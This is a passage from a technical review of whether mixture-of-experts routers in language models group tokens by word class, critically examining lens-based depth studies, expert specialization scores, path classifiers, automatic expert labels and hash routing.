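Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, followed this change through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B by finding the vocabulary entry that best matched the hidden state at each layer. In a text containing "musical chord into the intensities", the best match at "chord" was "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10. It was "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, which fits neither the word read nor the next one, and "into" from layer 18. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the switch came around layer 17, and it came similarly late in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Tokens in the same sentence can switch at different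 depths.

One researcher could therefore label the position of "chord" as a noun and another as a preposition, and each label would suit a different part of the model. A study can't be compared with others unless it specifies whether its labels describe the word just read or the next word. The same ambiguity affects routers, because a router near the top of a model receives a hidden state that may already relate more to the next word than to the one just read.

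Ferrando and Voita colored their map by the class of the token read and by that of the next token, and the contribution patterns followed the class of the token read more closely. They suggest that the lower layers process the input generically, while the upper layers, which prepare the output, depend on much besides word class. The comparison slightly favors the token read because they took the next token from the text rather than from the model's prediction, so only the next-token label was wrong when the model predicted a different token.

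The class of the current token is also related to the class of the next one. A determiner usually comes before a noun or an adjective, so a component that responds only to "the" will seem to predict nouns. Telling the two apart would require comparing positions where the current token is the same but the next token's class differs, and positions where the current token differs but the next token's class is the same.

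### The depth at which predictions appear

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave each of four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) 100,000 Wikipedia passages that broke off at random points. They tagged the part of speech of the word that the model predicted next and looked for the first layer at which that word was already the top candidate.

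This requires a way to read predictions from the middle of a model. At the top, a model normalizes its last hidden state and multiplies it by an output table U to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The simplest method, the logit lens, does the same with the hidden state h of an earlier layer. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, which first applies a correction learned separately for each layer:

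scores = U · norm(A·h + b)

Training sets A and b so that the resulting probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones.

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, predicted determiners first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average. Adpositions (in English, mostly prepositions) and punctuation were also early, while adjectives, verbs and nouns took until about layer 20. The other two models showed the same division. Predicted function words and punctuation marks were almost twice as likely as predicted content words to be the top candidate at layer 10.

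Early layers rank common tokens highest almost regardless of the text, so their top candidates don't show that models settle grammar first and meaning later. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top candidates at the first layer, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80 percent of these early candidates had changed by the last layer.

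If a layer ranked "the" first for every text, then each time the model ended up predicting "the", the method would record that the prediction had appeared at that layer, even though the ranking didn't depend on the text. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer from which the predicted token stayed in first place, and found the same division between classes. This second measure excludes cases where the token ranked first briefly and then dropped, but it still counts a default guess that happens to be right, because that guess can stay first through every later layer. The comparison at layer 10 has the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues themselves attribute the early appearance of function words to their frequency.

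The lens itself could produce some of these defaults. If an early hidden state contains little information about the next token, the best the correction can do is reproduce the model's average prediction, with "the" near the top, and b alone could do that. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still one of the most common early candidates. This makes it less likely that the lens is biased toward "the". However, with the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, though that lens is known to be unreliable there.

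The text used to train a lens can also affect its results. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one kind of lens to Ministral-3-8B twice, once on English and once on Chinese. At one layer the two versions gave different top tokens for every prompt, although the hidden states were identical. They did not test the tuned lens, but its results also come from a correction fitted to particular text, so "layer 5" is best taken as a rough figure.

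### Frequency and predictability

Gupta and colleagues also found that depth can vary widely within one word class. They asked the models for facts whose answers took several tokens, such as "New York City", and kept the correct answers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer appeared at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. All three words of "New York City" are part of a proper noun, but "City" is much easier to predict after "New York". The 15-layer difference is as large as the one between determiners and content words, so predictability alone can produce a gap of that size.

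Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, separated these influences statistically, though they studied learning during training, not depth. They trained five small models and measured how surprising each of a million tokens still was at the end of training. A token's frequency explained 26.8 percent of the variation. Its probability given the four tokens before it added 32.5 percentage points, and its word class, entered last, added 0.9. For the time at which the models learned a token, frequency explained 76.3 percent of the variation and word class added 1.4 points. Because frequency was entered before word class, any variation that both could explain is attributed to frequency, so the small additions mean that word class explains little beyond the factors entered before it. A similar analysis of Gupta and colleagues' layers would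 directly test their result.

Function words are not always more predictable than content words. *Information from coincidences* (2026) groups the positions in a generated text by word class and measures how strongly different sources of prediction agree on the next token. Agreement was high at particles, prepositions, punctuation, conjunctions and pronouns, but auxiliaries such as "has" ranked with the content words. The text had only 40 tokens, so this is weak evidence, but auxiliaries would be a good test case for separating the effects of word class and predictability.

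A component can promote function words without representing them as a class. In the last feed-forward network of GPT-2 Small, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found five neurons (single units of the network) that together push the prediction toward "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. These tokens belong to four word classes, but all are very common, and the neurons are most active where the model's prediction seems uncertain.

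### Averages and single tokens

Determiners can have an average depth of 5 even if none of them appears at layer 5. For example, three quarters could appear at layer 1, where the model's default guess happens to be right, and the rest at layer 17. We need to know how much depth varies within each class before we can say anything about single tokens.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, looked at this variation for a different property, the need for nonlinear computation. Without the nonlinear function between its two tables of numbers, a feed-forward network can only take weighted sums of its input. For 23 of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh fitted the best network of this simpler, linear kind and put it in place of the original. The cost at each token is the resulting change in the model's prediction error:

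δ = error with the linear network − error with the original

The replacement had a larger average effect on content words than on punctuation at every layer, but the effect varied far more within each class than between the two. At layer 12, the median effect was 0.003, so the replacement made almost no difference to most tokens, while the most affected 5 percent had effects above 0.45.

Statisticians express this by splitting the total variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) in two:

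total variance = variance between class averages + average variance within classes

Word class explains little of the variance in cost. Balogh used 13 features of each token, including word class and frequency, and together they explained 0.2 percent of the variance at layer 1, 1.3 percent at layer 12 and 0.8 percent at layer 23. Suppose word class alone accounted for the full 1.3 percent, with two equally common classes and bell-shaped distributions. If we drew one token from each class, the token from the class with the higher average would have the higher cost only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

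Such a difference can be real, and with enough data it will be statistically significant. In the regressions by Chang and colleagues, every feature passed the significance test, including some that explained a tenth of a percentage point, because there were a million tokens. An engineer could use the class averages to estimate the total computation for a long text, but they are nearly useless for deciding which tokens need the full network.

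Balogh also trained a small classifier to make that decision, which amounts to a router with two experts, the linear network and the original. Across the layers of GPT-2 Medium, the direction the classifier relied on had correlations of 0.18 to 0.62 with whether a token was a function word, which at first suggested that its choices followed grammar. To test whether the need for nonlinearity belongs to particular words, Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear network did much worse on average than the original at layer 12, then measured them again in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that turned up, only 47 still qualified, and for 40 the linear network now did better than the original. The correlation between the old and new performance gaps was 0.041, and in fiction it was −0.062. Some of this instability is probably noise, since a token needed only ten occurrences to be listed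 and a single extreme value could raise its average.

Balogh's explanation is that function words appear in more predictable contexts and that the classifier responds to the context. The scores support this only weakly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier given only what context had added to the hidden state scored 0.605 at layer 23, compared with 0.567 for one given only the token's starting vector. But one given only "token type" (Balogh's term elsewhere for broad categories such as content words and punctuation) scored 0.607, and one given the complete hidden state scored only 0.609.

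## Reading word class from expert paths

The routers of a mixture-of-experts model are part of it from the start, unlike the classifier that Balogh added to a finished model. People first reported grammatical patterns in the routers' choices after reading through lists of tokens.

### Early observations in ST-MoE

*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with an older, two-part design. An encoder reads text with some stretches replaced by placeholders, and a decoder writes the missing stretches. Each part had six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts apiece. The researchers ran a batch of text through the model and looked at which tokens each expert received. Some encoder experts received mainly punctuation, and others mainly verbs, proper names, numbers, or conjunctions and articles.

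Some of these lists are better evidence of grouping than others. The one for conjunctions and articles consists mostly of "the" and "and", so a router that had learned only those two words could have produced it. The verb expert received more varied words, such as "died", "posted", "felt" and "disagree". In a version trained on several languages, one expert received "for" and "and" along with French "pour" and Chinese 和 ("and"), so shared spelling cannot fully explain the grouping. However, Zoph and colleagues picked these examples from among many experts with no clear specialty.

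They found no such pattern in the decoder. They calculated the entropy of the placeholders' spread over the experts, which would be 3.5 if all 32 experts were used evenly. Every decoder layer scored 3.4. The encoder scored 2.2 at its first layer and 1.2 at its last, and 1.2 is about what even use of three experts would give. These figures cover only the placeholders, not the word classes.

Zoph and colleagues suspected that the training task was responsible. Their balancing rule applied within small groups of tokens. The decoder's groups were smaller than the encoder's (456 tokens against 2,048) and contained more placeholders, which left less variety to divide among the experts. The same rule may explain why the multilingual experts did not split by language. Each group held only a few sequences, in one or a few languages, so every expert had to process whatever languages were in the group.

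Fedus, Dean and Zoph later warned in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) that when experts show no visible specialization, there may be no useful patterns, or the patterns may be hard to see. Reading lists of the tokens sent to each expert cannot show which is true.

### How tightly word classes concentrate

Antoine and colleagues used counts instead of relying on reading. All six of their models are decoders trained to predict the next token, so they should have found little if the decoder itself had been the obstacle in ST-MoE. They sampled 5,000 random English sentences from OntoNotes, a tagged text collection, or 116,379 tokens with Mixtral's tokenizer.

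For each word class and layer, they found the k experts that received the most tokens of that class, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token. The specialization score is those experts' share of the class:

specialization = 100 · (tokens of the class handled by its k busiest experts) / (all tokens of the class)

For the comparison with an even spread to work, a token that goes to two experts has to count once for each. In Phi-3.5-MoE, which uses 2 of 16 experts, 100 commas would produce 200 assignments. If 150 of these went to the same two experts, the score would be 75, against 12.5 for an even spread. The model's actual scores for eight of the classes were:

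| Word class | Share of sample (%) | Average over layers | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 9.7 | 64.2 | 84.5 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 2.4 | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| Determiner | 10.1 | 52.5 | 71.9 |
| Preposition or postposition | 10.3 | 51.7 | 72.3 |
| Noun | 18.0 | 45.1 | 61.2 |
| Verb | 15.5 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| Adverb | 4.8 | 40.5 | 60.5 |
| Adjective | 6.1 | 39.4 | 58.4 |

Punctuation had the highest average in all six models, with a peak of 84.5 percent. Coordinating conjunctions and determiners each reached a higher figure, 87.4 percent. Determiners did so in Mixtral, where an even spread would give 25 percent.

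The number of different words in a class fits this order better than the class's frequency does, as it did for the sparse features in Llama-3-8B. Frequency does not explain the order, since adjectives are a third as common as nouns yet more scattered.

The scores are also somewhat too high. Antoine and colleagues chose the busiest experts for each class using the same tokens they scored, so even random routing would score above the even-spread figure. The effect is small for common classes and larger for rare ones. In Phi-3.5-MoE, where the even-spread figure is 12.5, random routing would give nouns just under 13 and the 82 symbols in the sample about 18.

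Unequal load is a bigger problem. If two experts take 30 percent of all tokens, a word class that has no influence on the router will still score 30 percent. Training discourages this imbalance but does not remove it. *MoEless* (2026), a study of how to run these models efficiently, describes expert popularity as highly skewed and examines Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the six models. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) reports that some experts in OLMoE received more than seven times the average number of tokens. One such expert would account for 11 percent of the assignments in its layer, nearly as much as eight experts together would receive under the even-spread baseline. A fairer baseline would be the share of all tokens that the same experts receive.

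Antoine and colleagues also used a measure that largely avoids this problem. It compares the mix of word classes that one expert receives, p, with the mix in the whole sample, q:

KL divergence = Σ p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) ), over all classes c

The score is zero when an expert's tokens have the same mix of parts of speech as the whole sample, regardless of how many tokens it receives. With natural logarithms, an expert that received only punctuation would score 2.3. Average scores ranged from 0.21 in DBRX and 0.23 in Mixtral to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the most specialized expert in each layer averaged 1.92. Some experts therefore receive a distinctive mix of parts of speech, and unequal load does not explain it.

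### Predicting the tag from the path

The score covers one layer at a time. To test whole paths, Antoine and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict which of 15 tags a token has, using only the list of experts that processed it. For Mixtral, the list has 64 entries. They trained the network on two thirds of the tokens and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Layers | Experts used | Accuracy, full path | Accuracy, top expert only | Specialization (even spread) |
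|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 2 of 16 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 48.5 (12.5) |
| DBRX | 40 | 4 of 16 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 51.9 (25.0) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 2 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 50.2 (25.0) |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 4 of 60 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 38.9 (6.7) |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 28 | 6 of 64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 43.6 (9.4) |
| OLMoE | 16 | 8 of 64 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 48.8 (12.5) |

The top expert at each layer is nearly as informative as the full list. The two measures disagree about OLMoE, which exceeds the even spread by more than any other model but has the least predictive paths. One reason may be that it has the fewest layers. Another may be that the classifier treated expert numbers as quantities, as if expert 7 resembled expert 8 more than expert 1, although the numbers are only names. The list of 64 entries for Mixtral implies this. Treating them this way probably lowers accuracy, especially in models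 with many experts, so the ranking is weak evidence about which model routes most by grammar.

The classifier often confused symbols with punctuation or numerals, and adverbs and adjectives with nouns or verbs. These mistakes make some grammatical sense, since "$" appears next to numbers and many adjectives also serve as nouns. They also lean toward the larger classes. When the evidence is weak, a classifier makes the fewest errors by guessing a common class, and nouns and verbs are the two most common in the sample. OLMoE's errors were more widespread, particularly among symbols, punctuation and adjectives.

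These results all come from English text, mostly short sentences, that the models processed as input rather than generated. They do not seem to depend on technical settings, since neither numerical precision nor additional training to follow instructions changed Mixtral's routes much.

### A dictionary does better

Antoine and colleagues also tried the much simpler method of giving each word form its most common tag. This was right 91 percent of the time, more often than predictions from any model's paths. They say that predicting from paths is harder because the classifier has no explicit information about the word's form.

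The reply is fair about the amount of information. Always guessing "noun" would be right 18 percent of the time, so a path that allows 89 percent accuracy must reveal a great deal about the token. But the reply doesn't support their further conclusion that the router captures syntactic information, because the path may only identify the word. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91 percent of the tokens in short passages from expert choices alone. The classifier could therefore recognize "the" by its path and supply the usual tag. If it recognized every word this way, its tags would be about 91 percent accurate. All six models score below that, so word recognition alone could account for their results.

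Antoine and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by token, which makes this shortcut easy. Common words occur in both sets, and even two pieces of one word, like "human" and "ities", can end up in different sets. The classifier can learn the route of "the" from thousands of examples and then be tested on it. Keeping every occurrence of certain nouns out of the training data would have shown whether the route of an unfamiliar noun resembles those of other nouns. A control with random tags, like the one Hewitt and Liang used for hidden states, would have measured how much the classifier memorized.

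Another experiment in the same study fits the word-identity explanation. Antoine and colleagues retrained the classifier on paths with more and more layers removed from the start or the end. In DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers reduced accuracy more than removing the last. Early hidden states identify the word but contain little context. If the paths mainly reflected a word's role in its sentence, we would expect the later layers to matter more.

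### What else a path distinguishes

The same token can take different paths, so word identity alone doesn't determine the path. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, plotted 500 paths of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons came from type annotations in Python code, introductions to a list or explanation, and times of day, and their paths differed visibly between these three settings. This shows that routing depends on context, but not that it depends on word class. A tagger would label many of these colons as punctuation in any of the settings, and the settings also differ in topic and neighboring tokens.

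To see what routers respond to, Ye and colleagues split each hidden state h into two parts:

h = h_visible + h_blind, where W·h_blind = 0

W is the router's table of weights, so the blind part contributes nothing to any expert's score. In all six models in the study, token identity was easier to read from the blind part than from the visible part. The difference was largest in the middle layers, and token identity influenced the visible part more near the first and last layers. This agrees with Antoine and colleagues' experiment, where early layers played a larger role and a classifier could use them to recognize words.

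Ye and colleagues collected about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and grouped the tokens that took exactly the same path through the middle layers (8 to 16) of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. One group contained "overseas" and the Chinese 海外 and 境外, which have similar meanings. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). They also clustered the visible and blind parts separately and took ten tokens from each cluster. On average, 4.3 of the ten were different tokens for the visible part and 1.1 for the blind part, so clusters based on the visible part mix different words much more.

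These groups are far narrower than word classes, but they can still make word class predictable, because a path used for words about nutrients is used mostly for nouns. A classifier trained to predict part-of-speech tags from paths would then score well even if the router grouped tokens only by meaning.

Gu and colleagues saw a similar variety in their own models. Besides the paths for punctuation, names and function words, they show one for verbs of speech, such as "said" and "explained", and one for expressions of time. Verbs of speech are a small part of one word class, while expressions of time can include nouns, numerals and adverbs. The clusters were tighter in PathMoE, their modified design in which several consecutive layers share one router, but they also appeared under ordinary routing, so the shared router did not create them.

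The word clouds that illustrate these clusters show the most frequent tokens on a few chosen paths. Most paths have too few tokens for a word cloud. Under ordinary routing, 7.18 million tokens took 6,263,708 different paths, so at least 74 percent of tokens were the only one on their path. In PathMoE, where tokens took 5,109,282 different paths, at least 42 percent were. The clusters therefore describe a minority of tokens in the ordinary model.

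Much of this variety may also be unnecessary. Gu and colleagues identified the 500 most common paths in one PathMoE model after 5,000 training steps, a little over 1 percent of the full run. When they allowed only those paths for the rest of training, the model averaged 48.9 percent on their benchmarks, against 48.7 percent without the restriction. So two tokens may take different paths even when the difference has little effect on the model's performance.

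### How automatic labels are made and scored

Reading token lists by hand is slow and can lead to the kind of selection that Zoph and colleagues admitted to. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee instead used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to describe every expert in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

They began with two million tokens of varied text, cut into snippets of 32 tokens. An expert that a router selects may still contribute almost nothing, so they measured how much it adds to the hidden state:

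strength = g · ‖E(x)‖

Here g is the weight the router gives the expert, and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. They ranked the snippets by their strongest token and kept the top 40 for each expert. Gemini received 20 of these snippets, with the expert's tokens marked, and a list of the words the expert's output made more likely. It then wrote a description of 3 to 12 words.

To score the label, they gave Gemini ten more of the expert's snippets, mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer, and asked which ones fit. Precision is the share of accepted snippets that really came from the expert, and recall is the share of the expert's ten snippets that Gemini accepted. The score combines them:

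F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, but accepting all 20 snippets would already give an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The labels also describe extreme cases. If the experts were used evenly, each OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label is based on the 20 snippets that Gemini read. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that experts typically serve a collection of unrelated narrow features, which no single sentence can describe well.

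A good score does not guarantee a correct label either. One OLMoE expert's label, which scored 0.88, was about names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones. Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely and found that it responds to fragments of spelling, such as "iy" and "az", that are common in such names.

They also tested 30 OLMoE labels on new sentences. For example, an expert labeled as handling fixed phrases should become active at the second "the" in "the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert, but it would select an arbitrary expert only one time in eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the expert 80 percent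 of the time. That is close to the 87.5 percent expected by chance, so the evidence for the labels comes from the sentences written to match them.

### Labels that mix grammar and topic

Many labels name a word class, but often with a restriction to one kind of text. These are shortened versions of six labels from OLMoE:

| Expert | Label |
|---|---|
| Layer 4, expert 14 | Articles, before a noun or adjective |
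| Layer 7, expert 52 | Function words in formal titles of organizations, courts and academic institutions |
| Layer 9, expert 3 | Negation and exclusion: "not", "never", "without" |
| Layer 9, expert 58 | Common function words in various contexts |
| Layer 9, expert 61 | Function words in open-source software licenses |
| Layer 9, expert 62 | Personal and reflexive pronouns |

If the label for expert 52 is right, neither word class nor word identity could explain its role, because the "of" in "Court of Appeal" is the same word, with the same tag, as the "of" in "a cup of tea". Layer 9 has one expert for function words in general and another for those in software licenses, so a token's class and its surroundings would both affect its route. Expert 3 combines a particle, an adverb and a preposition with related meanings.

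However, Gemini can wrongly limit a label to one topic. It labeled one Qwen3 expert as handling connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical propositions. The label scored only 0.30 because Gemini then judged that it didn't fit most of the expert's own snippets, which came from technical, business and everyday texts. Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to explanations and general truths on any subject, and that mentions of Murphy's Law and Socrates had led to the wrong label. To check expert 52 for the same error, one could compare how often "of" is routed to it in the names of courts and in other phrases.

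### What an expert receives and what it does

Herbst and colleagues distinguish the tokens that an expert receives from the tokens that its output promotes. To compare the two, they sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They then measured how far an expert's mix of clusters departs from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They also subtracted the score that a random expert with the same number of tokens would get, a correction for small samples that Antoine and colleagues' specialization score lacks. With 5,000 clusters, the experts they studied in detail scored as follows:

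| Expert in OLMoE | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Closes brackets in mathematical notation | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Completes terms from role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Responds to name fragments ("iy", "az") | 0.176 | 0.130 |

In the late layers, the scores for promoted tokens rose sharply and were highest with the finest clusters. Herbst and colleagues take this to mean that late experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. The comparison between coarse and fine clusters is weaker evidence than it appears, because finer clusters tend to give higher scores for any expert. Merging clusters can hide a difference between two mixes but never create one. The individual cases support their conclusion better.

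The role-playing expert receives mostly conjunctions, prepositions and other common connecting words, and its output promotes words like "dungeon", "raid" and "spell". Researchers would classify it as a function-word expert if they tagged the tokens it received, but as a games expert if they examined its output. An expert path records only which experts received a token, so a path through this expert could help a classifier predict "preposition" even though the expert is making words about games more likely.

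## What a path can carry without any grammatical rule

A path can reveal a token's word class even if nothing in the router works like a rule about nouns or punctuation. The router may only pass on similarities already present among the hidden states, treat every word as a separate case, or respond to the text's topic. Any of these would make routes match word classes to some extent, so a match is weak evidence of such a rule until we know how large it would be without any grouping by grammar.

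### Similar hidden states, similar experts

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove a limit on how differently a router can score two tokens. In simplified form, with x₁ and x₂ for the hidden states and W for the router's table of weights, it is:

‖W·x₁ − W·x₂‖ ≤ c · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + remainder

The bars stand for straight-line distance, so the left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of expert scores. On the right, c is the most that W can stretch a difference between hidden states along the directions in which they vary most, and the remainder covers all other directions. Because the router only takes weighted sums, the difference between the scores equals W applied to the difference between the states. Wang and colleagues split the difference between the states into a part along the main directions and a part along the rest. The bound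 follows because the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths.

In the toy router from the background section, c is about 1.77. The comma (1, 2) and the semicolon (1, 1.5) are 0.5 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 0.89, and they actually differ by 0.71. The comma and "cat" are 3.16 apart, so their scores can differ by up to 5.60, and the actual difference is 5.12.

Although close hidden states must get similar router scores, distant ones may too. Mixtral's router turns 4,096 numbers into eight scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 4,088 independent directions without affecting any score. These directions make up the "blind" part of the hidden state, which Ye and colleagues separated from the visible part.

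To check the result, Wang and colleagues ran 16 passages of web text through five models and compared all pairs of tokens at a middle layer. The pairs formed a triangle on a plot of score distance against hidden-state distance. Pairs with similar states had similar scores, while pairs with different states had scores that ranged from similar to very different. They examined the formula more closely in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the remainder was negligible but the real score differences were far below the limit. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the triangle supports only sufficiency, since some pairs with different states also had similar scores.

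Similar scores can also lead to different experts, because the router picks only the top k. The toy router sends the nearly identical states (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2) to different pairs, experts 1 and 3 for the first and experts 1 and 2 for the second. Real models show the same effect. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth choice changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. Lower choices thus depend partly on small differences, which may be why Antoine and colleagues' classifier lost so little when it used only the top expert at each layer.

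For word classes, this means that tokens that already cluster in the hidden states will mostly share experts. The formula doesn't guarantee that different clusters go to different experts, but two other facts make this likely. Training spreads tokens across the experts, and routers respond mainly to the largest numbers in the hidden state. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's top expert from only the 2 percent of numbers with the largest values, and the probes were right 38 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 4 percent for random sets of the same size. If nouns and punctuation differ strongly in those largest numbers, their routes will tend to differ too.

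Linear probes can already distinguish word classes in hidden states with high accuracy, so we should expect some separation in routing too. Finding it adds little to the probe results.

The similarities that determine routing also change from layer to layer. In Ye and colleagues' six models, the visible part of the hidden state predicted the top expert at the same layer with about 99 percent accuracy, but at the next layer with only about 35 percent. Two nouns can therefore share an expert at one layer because they are alike in one respect, then go to different experts at the next layer, where routing depends on a different similarity.

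### One arbitrary path per word

A router could ignore similarity and give each vocabulary entry its own fixed path, chosen at random. Only five layers would be needed for the 32,000 entries in Mixtral's vocabulary, because choosing one of eight experts at each layer gives 8⁵ = 32,768 paths.

One way to assign paths without any grammatical rule is to shuffle the vocabulary, number the entries, and write each number in base 8. Entry 12,345 becomes 30071. If the digits 0 to 7 stand for experts 1 to 8, its path is 4, 1, 1, 8, 2. This path doesn't depend on the entry's meaning, grammar or frequency, or on the sentence it appears in.

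Anyone with a list of the paths could still identify word classes by finding the entry with a given path, such as 4, 1, 1, 8, 2, and choosing the tag that entry most often has. This would be as accurate as looking up each word's most common tag in a dictionary, which Jurafsky and Martin put at about 92 percent on English newspaper text. A dictionary of tokens would do a little worse than one of words, since a token like "human" can belong to several words. The paths of the six real models that Antoine and colleagues studied gave 75 to 89 percent accuracy.

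The arbitrary router would also seem to specialize. If "the" makes up 60 percent of the determiners in a text, the expert that happens to get "the" at each layer would receive at least 60 percent of them, compared with 12.5 percent if they were evenly distributed. Nouns include thousands of different words, so they would be spread almost evenly. As in real models, closed classes would look more specialized than open ones, but here only because they contain few words.

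Arbitrary paths would not reproduce everything, however. In Phi-3.5-MoE, the two experts that received the most nouns handled 45 percent of them on average. With arbitrary paths, they would handle only a little more than the even share of 12.5 percent. Some of the excess may come from experts that receive many tokens of every kind, but real routers probably group nouns in some way.

Engineers have built arbitrary routers like this, and they work well. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router with a lookup table that assigned each vocabulary entry to an expert before training began. They trained models on Reddit discussions, with a vocabulary of 8,008 entries and 64 experts in a single layer. The table below gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

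| How the layer chooses an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No choice (one ordinary feed-forward network) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Random expert for each vocabulary entry | 23.22 |
| Same expert for similar entries | 23.90 |
| Different experts for similar entries | 23.17 |
| Expert fixed by the previous token | 24.16 |

The random table did better than the learned router, and sending similar words to the same expert did worse than assigning words at random. Roller and colleagues suggest that a model needs extra capacity most for telling similar words apart, which is easier if they go to different experts. The learned router did better in some of their other tests, including one with a much larger vocabulary. Still, the results show that experts can be useful without corresponding to any class of words.

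Roller and colleagues also tried five layers of 16 experts. When all five layers used the same table, there were only 16 possible paths for the 8,008 entries, and perplexity was 23.74. When each layer had its own table, there were about a million possible paths, so nearly every entry had a path of its own, and perplexity was 23.21. The arrangement that made words easier to identify from their paths also predicted text better.

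*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the company DeepSeek, describes fixed assignment of experts by vocabulary entry in the first three mixture-of-experts layers. In each of these layers, the smaller model uses 6 of 256 experts for each token, plus one expert that processes every token. There are about 370 billion ways to choose 6 experts from 256, so even one of these layers could give each of the roughly 128,000 vocabulary entries its own combination. A study that included these layers would probably find that paths predict word class well, even though the routing in them cannot depend on the sentence.

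### How much a real path says about the word

A real router's choices reveal a lot about which word it received, although it is not a lookup table. Nuriyev and Kulp recorded the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts at each of 24 layers, on 100 million tokens of web text. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the text from these choices alone. On 10 million other tokens, it predicted the exact token 91.2 percent of the time.

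The second model reached that figure by reading the paths of 32 consecutive tokens together. When a token's own path was unclear, the model could use the neighboring paths and what it had learned about which words tend to follow each other. A simpler network given only the token's own path was right 63.1 percent of the time. That result is the better comparison for Antoine and colleagues' classifier, which also used one path at a time.

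If a classifier recognized 63 percent of tokens and tagged them with a dictionary's 91 percent accuracy, these tokens would contribute roughly 57 percentage points. To reach the 75 to 89 percent that Antoine and colleagues report, it would also have to find the right class for about 48 to 86 percent of the tokens it did not recognize. The lower end is plausible because many mistakes would be between near-identical entries of the same class, such as "the" and "The", and gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary of 201,088 entries has room for many of these. The upper end is harder to explain unless different words of the same class tend to have similar paths. The models and classifiers differ, so this calculation only hints that word recognition may not account for the best scores by itself.

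A path has enough capacity to identify a word. Identifying one of 201,088 vocabulary entries takes at most 17.6 bits. Choosing 4 experts from 32 allows 35,960 combinations, which is about 15 bits per layer and 363 bits over 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp measured how unevenly the model uses these combinations and got 206 bits. This is still an upper limit, because choices at different layers carry some of the same information.

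The same word can take many paths, so most of a path's remaining room must go to other things. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 C programs for the same sorting task, then compared which 8 of its 256 experts it used at matching positions. The table gives the number of experts that two tokens share, divided by the number that either uses. Two random choices of 8 experts would score 0.016. "Equivalent" programs are those that compiled to identical machine instructions.

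| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, other programs | Different tokens, other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

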